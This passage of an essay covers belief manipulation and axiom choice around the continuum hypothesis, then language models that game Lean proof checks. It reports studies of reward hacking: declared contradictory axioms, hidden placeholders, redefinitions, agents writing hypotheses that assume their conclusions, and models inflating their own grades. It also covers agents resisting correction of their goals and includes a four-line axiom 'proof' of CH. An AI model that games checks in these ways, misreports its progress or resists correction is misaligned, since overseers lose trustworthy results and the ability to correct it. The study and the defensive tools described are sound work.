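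The bounds are weak for most sentences. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that the weights add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given size. At most 100 can have a weight of 1%, and the credence of a sentence with a weight of one in a million could still move between almost 0 and almost 1. Another commenter calls the repair "a bit cheaty", because the reasoner never learns that somebody is choosing what it sees. The guarantee about the limit is more useful, because an agent that eventually looks at every theorem can delay an unwelcome conclusion but can't avoid it. However, an agent that permanently leaves out the unwelcome theorems can still influence where its credence ends up.

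Demski also found a conflict between resisting manipulation and not wanting to change oneself. He had argued that an agent planning ahead would want its future beliefs to follow from its present ones by the ordinary rule for updating on proofs. An agent that used another rule would want to rewrite itself to use this one, which would make it easier to manipulate. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he later called the assumptions behind this argument highly questionable, partly because of the theorem about manipulation.

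### The order in which axioms arrive

The order in which someone encounters axioms matters, as it does for theorems. A participant in the discussion of Garrabrant's ideas about caring for worlds described a dilemma for anyone with a policy for accepting new mathematics. Suppose the policy would never accept both a sentence in some circumstances and its negation in others. Then everything it could ever accept is fixed in advance, and by Tarski's theorem on truth, there is stronger mathematics that it will never accept. Otherwise, for some sentence, the person will accept whichever they encounter first, the sentence or its negation. They may then not have this limit, but a teacher can mislead them.

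This could happen with CH if an agent follows the tempting policy of accepting any axiom that settles many open questions and doesn't contradict the axioms it already has. If it reads about V = L first, it accepts V = L, which implies CH. It must then reject measurable cardinals, because Scott's theorem shows that they can't exist if V = L. If it reads about measurable cardinals first, it accepts them and must reject V = L. If it reads about Woodin's star axiom first, it accepts that axiom and concludes that CH is false. An agent that would like CH to be true could therefore reach that conclusion by choosing to read about V = L first.

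The agent can reduce the problem by asking, before it accepts an axiom, whether it would have accepted a rival axiom if it had met that one first. If so, it accepts neither. Under this rule it would leave out all these axioms and remain undecided about CH. But it can be hard for the agent to work out what it would have accepted, and a cautious agent may leave out some true axioms.

How bad each side of the dilemma is depends on the sentence. A fixed limit is harmless if the agent never needs anything beyond it, and failing to accept a truth doesn't make the agent believe a falsehood. If a policy makes the agent's answer about whether a machine halts depend on the order, the agent can make false predictions. But if the multiverse view is right, a policy that makes its answer about CH depend on the order only affects which universe the agent talks about.

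### What it costs to judge by present values

An agent that judges every change by its present beliefs and values won't install a utility function that always returns 1, and won't add CH to its axioms just to make itself believe CH. Everitt and colleagues list some disadvantages of this design. If the designers gave the agent the wrong utility function, it will resist correction, because the correction would be a loss by its present function. If the agent is meant to learn its goals from experience, it may modify itself so that it no longer learns.

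Once an agent with a verdict goal has adopted CH, it could strongly resist having its old axioms restored. That would lower its utility by 1, as much as it gains from ten days of sorting post. Ring and Orseau found that a reward-maximising agent with a delusion box can come to behave like an agent that aims only to preserve its own code. An agent with a truth goal would have less reason to resist, since nobody can make CH false by editing its axioms.

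Building uncertainty into the goal avoids part of the problem. Suppose the designers asked for CH to be true, and might have meant true of all sets or only of the constructible ones. An agent that settles on the likelier reading will see a later correction as a loss, whereas an agent whose goal is whatever the designers meant gains, by its present values, from finding out which reading they meant. Everitt and Hutter's agent similarly has probabilities over possible utility functions and learns from its rewards which one is right.

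The agent must also be able to learn new axioms, and a rule that demands proof makes this hard. Schmidhuber grants that his machine must ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement. Suppose such a machine starts from Peano arithmetic and someone offers it a prize for committing to Kirby and Paris's rule for beating a hydra. The machine can't prove that the rule always wins, so it turns the offer down.

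An agent that uses probabilities can do better. Suppose that accepting "ZFC is consistent" would save it a search for contradictions, a gain of 0.2, but that relying on the axiom would lose it 5 if the axiom were false. If the agent is 99% sure of the axiom, accepting it is worth 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.148, more than the 0.1 for sorting the post. If it is only 95% sure, accepting the axiom is worth −0.06. An agent that judges by present values can therefore still accept axioms it can't prove, as long as it has good reasons to be confident in them.

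The agent can also plan to revise its credence in the continuum hypothesis (CH). If its credence is 0.5, and reading the arguments about CH is equally likely to raise it to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2, then reading them reduces its expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.16. Adopting CH as an axiom would increase that error to 0.5. By its present beliefs, then, the agent should read the arguments and accept whatever credence they lead to, but it shouldn't choose that credence in advance.

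The remaining difficulty is that what counts as a good reason can change too. Many who accept projective determinacy do so partly because of its consequences, so they treat consequences as evidence for an axiom. An agent that counts only proofs as evidence will not raise its credence in an axiom, however many attractive consequences the axiom has. It would also have to refuse to start counting consequences, even if that were a better standard, because the change would be a mistake by its present standards.

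## Proof assistants that accept any declared axiom

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Many proof assistants let users declare their own axioms, so a user can declare the continuum hypothesis (CH) as an axiom and then prove it. Language models now write many proofs for these programs, and some have learned to pass the check without proving the theorem.

### CH in four lines

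Lean, a widely used proof assistant, treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. Users mostly build the object with commands that search for steps automatically. Bugs in these commands rarely matter, because a smaller program called the kernel checks that the finished object has the right type.

An axiom declaration introduces an object of a chosen type without building it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, there are no further requirements, so the statement can be unproved, independent or false. These four lines prove CH:

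```lean
import Mathlib
axiom ch : ∀ S : Set ℝ, S.Countable ∨ Nonempty (S ≃ ℝ)
theorem my_proof : ∀ S : Set ℝ, S.Countable ∨ Nonempty (S ≃ ℝ) := ch
#print axioms my_proof
```

The first line loads Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics. The second declares CH as an axiom called `ch`. The third states CH again as a theorem and gives `ch` as the proof, which the kernel accepts. The fourth lists the axioms the theorem depends on, which include `ch` and the standard axioms that Mathlib's real numbers rely on.

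Lean has three standard axioms. One makes equivalent statements equal, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one lets users treat related objects as a single object. With these axioms, Lean's logic has a model in ZFC plus some large cardinals, a theory that doesn't settle the continuum hypothesis (CH). So unless these cardinals lead to a contradiction, nobody can prove CH from the three axioms alone.

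The kernel checks whether steps follow, not whether the axioms are consistent, so it would also accept the negation of CH as an axiom. It would even accept CH and its negation together, which would make every statement provable. If an agent's goal is for the kernel to accept its file, it has a verdict goal, because the file includes the axioms. If its goal is a proof from the three standard axioms, it has a proof goal. Declaring `ch` achieves the first goal but not the second.

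A Lean user can also write `sorry` in place of a proof. In a discussion on the Lean users' forum (rzeta0, Miller and Buzzard, 2024), Miller explains that `sorry` invokes an axiom, `sorryAx`, from which one can prove anything, and that only convention makes people read it as an unfinished proof. Lean prints a warning about `sorry` and includes `sorryAx` in the list of axioms.

Declaring an axiom can also be honest. Rute (2025) points out that some problems in the CombiBench test set use axioms. The 2026 paper *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* publishes its lists of axioms, and one entry shows the three standard axioms followed by a declared assumption named `ParaphraseOracle`. A reader can see what the result assumes and decide whether to believe it. In a later post, Rute estimates that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

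### What a correct answer would point to

If someone asks for a proof of the continuum hypothesis, the right reply is that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute it, and Lean can check a proof of that. *A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (Han and van Doorn, 2020) presents one, completed in an earlier version of Lean. The result was number 24 on a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalise, and as of 2019 it was one of six not yet formalised.

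Han and van Doorn's code represents the sentences of set theory as data. A proof is a tree built by eight rules, and "ZFC proves CH" means that there is a tree for CH that uses only the axioms of ZFC. To show that no such tree exists for CH or for its negation, they used two models in which a sentence can have values between true and false. The axioms of ZFC all have the value "true" in both models, while CH has the value "false" in one and "true" in the other. They built both models by forcing, without using Gödel's L.

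Declaring `ch` has no effect on this theorem. The axiom is about Lean's own real numbers, while the theorem is about trees built from a fixed list of axioms, so a user can accept both. But if a user declared "ZFC proves CH" as an axiom, that axiom would contradict the theorem, and every statement would become provable.

Han and van Doorn's theorem omits the usual proviso that ZFC is consistent, because Lean's logic is strong enough to prove that it is. *The formal verification of the ctm approach to forcing* (2022), which formalises forcing in a different proof assistant, says that Han and van Doorn assumed "a rather strong metatheory". Someone who doubts these stronger assumptions can add the proviso back to the theorem.

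### Training a model to pass the check

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often language models declare CH as an axiom when asked to prove it. The available counts cover several kinds of trick on other theorems, many of them competition problems.

In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan describe how a model learned such tricks. They rewarded the model when Lean accepted its file and the target theorem in the file matched the one in the problem, but the model could change everything else in the file. When its success rate shot up around the 80th step of training, the researchers investigated and found nine ways of cheating. One was to declare an axiom, in their example a contradiction, and derive the target from it. Another was to insert a command before the theorem to stop Lean from reading any further. A third was to redefine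 a notion in the problem, for instance so that every power of a number equals 0.

The researchers wrote a stricter check that compares the structure of the file with the original problem. They then went back to step 80 and continued training with the stricter check as the reward. To compare the two versions of the model, they gave each 1,024 problems from the training set.

| Reward after step 80 | Passed the old checks | Also passed the stricter check |
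|---|---|---|
| Old checks | 999 | 286 |
| Stricter check | 702 | 499 |

713 of the first model's 999 apparent successes were fake. The paper doesn't report how many of these fakes used an added axiom. The second model produced 203 fakes, but it found many more genuine proofs.

This is an example of a verdict goal, at least during training. The model didn't run the check, but it supplied the axioms and definitions that the check relied on, and the reward depended only on the result. Both versions started from the same model at step 80, so the comparison also shows that the reward made a difference. It doesn't show whether the model had anything like an intention to cheat.

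Wang and colleagues also use axioms legitimately. When their prover works on a long proof, the system saves memory by replacing the lemmas it has already proved with axioms, which need no proofs. This is safe because the proofs exist. The prompt forbids the model to introduce its own axioms and lets it answer "UNPROVABLE". That would be a reasonable answer for CH, but it would also be the answer for a false statement, so it wouldn't show that the negation of CH is unprovable too.

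### Placeholders that a word search misses

A model can also use an axiom without declaring one. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested three provers and ran `#print axioms` on every proof that Lean had accepted. Some of the accepted proofs from one prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, depended on `sorryAx` even though the word `sorry` didn't appear in them. These proofs used a command that searches the library for a useful result and, under certain conditions, leaves a placeholder without the usual sign of one.

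The fake proofs were all for PutnamBench, a set of 659 problems from a university mathematics competition. Vamshi and Yang compared two methods, each with 32 or 128 attempts per problem. In one, they asked for complete proofs. The other, a tree search, split each problem into smaller goals and made more attempts at those that had led to accepted proofs.

| Method | Attempts | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
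|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Complete proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

The tree search produced more fakes than complete-proof generation, but also more genuine proofs. With 128 attempts, fakes made up about 43% of its apparent successes, compared with 44% for complete-proof generation, even though the search is guided by whether Lean accepts a proof, which could favour the trick. Vamshi and Yang don't blame the search for the fakes. They found none among the accepted proofs of the other two provers.

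These counts are evidence of faulty proofs, but not that the prover had a verdict goal. Its earlier training may have rewarded the trick, but the audit, unlike the experiment at Meituan, didn't compare the prover with a version trained with a better check.

### Checks against a fixed list

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as "malicious" ones, which are written to mislead the user. For the riskiest cases, it recommends a program called comparator. The user states the theorem in a separate, trusted file, and comparator builds the proposed proof in isolation, rechecks it with the kernel, and confirms that it proves the trusted statement. For everyday use, *AXLE* (2026) describes a faster tool that rejects `sorry` and any axiom other than the three standard ones. Either tool would reject the four-line proof of CH, but the faster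 one doesn't guard against code that inserts unchecked results directly into Lean's records.

Checking the list turns a verdict goal into a proof goal, but only if the model can't edit the list of permitted axioms.

Some axioms get into a proof without anyone declaring them. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus short proof that Lean accepted. `#print axioms` showed a fourth axiom, which the `native_decide` command had added. That command runs compiled code and accepts the result as true, so the proof depends on the compiler being correct. Trail of Bits wrote the proof to expose a problem in Lean, so it isn't evidence of what models do.

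Checking which axioms a proof uses isn't enough either, because the theorem's own statement can contain the assumption. "If CH, then CH" has a proof that uses no new axiom, and a careless reader could mistake it for a proof of CH. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes subtler errors of this kind made by AI agents. Under human supervision, the agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days to prove a theorem from quantum complexity theory. One lemma was supposed to construct a measurement, but an early version assumed that the measurement existed. In another case, the agents wrote a definition that made the equation they had to prove hold by definition.

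For a while, the number of `sorry` placeholders understated the work remaining in this project. On 29 April only one was left, but 114 of the 283 target statements were still not fully formalised. When reviewers made the agents restore the intended statements, the number of placeholders rose to ten before falling to zero. Lu and colleagues also added a check for hypotheses that repeat a theorem's conclusion. The finished proof uses only standard axioms, and a mathematician who had co-written the theorem's original proof compared the final statements with the published ones.

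At first, the agents' instructions counted a task as finished when its theorem compiled, which invites this kind of mistake. But nobody tested whether a different rule would have reduced such mistakes. The episode therefore shows that there were faulty statements and a poor measure of progress, but it's unclear whether the agents were pursuing that measure.

People still need to read independence proofs too. OpenAI announced a proof that the Partition Principle doesn't imply the axiom of choice. (The principle is that if one set can be mapped onto another, the second is no larger than the first.) ChatGPT wrote a Lean version, but the set theorist Asaf Karagila says he hasn't read it and doesn't intend to. Even if the Lean version depends on no unexpected axioms, someone has to confirm that its definitions are the ones set theorists use.

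### Models that grade themselves

A model has to find a trick to get past a proof assistant's check, but in Africa and Ting's experiment it only had to write down a high number. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Training cycled for 500 rounds through 100 examples of each task.

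In the first of three versions of the training, the reward was an outside score. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the outside score. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. The second and third versions used the same prompt and differed only in whether the grade was the reward, so if grades exceeded the outside score by more in the third version, the reward was responsible.

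On summaries, grades exceeded the outside score in both the second and third versions, but by more in the third. On film reviews, they exceeded it by about 0.20 in the third version, and the excess was close to zero or negative in the second. Mistral got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and game the reward at the same time.

Some of the excess on summaries in the second version may come from a fault in the outside score rather than from overconfidence. The score measured how many words a summary shared with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. The same fault affects both versions, so it doesn't explain why grades exceeded the score by more when they counted as reward.

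The third version had a verdict goal by design, since only the model's own evaluation determined its reward. The second version had no such goal, and its inflated grades are ordinary errors. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might instead raise their grades to influence whether people deploy them, even if the grades don't count as reward.
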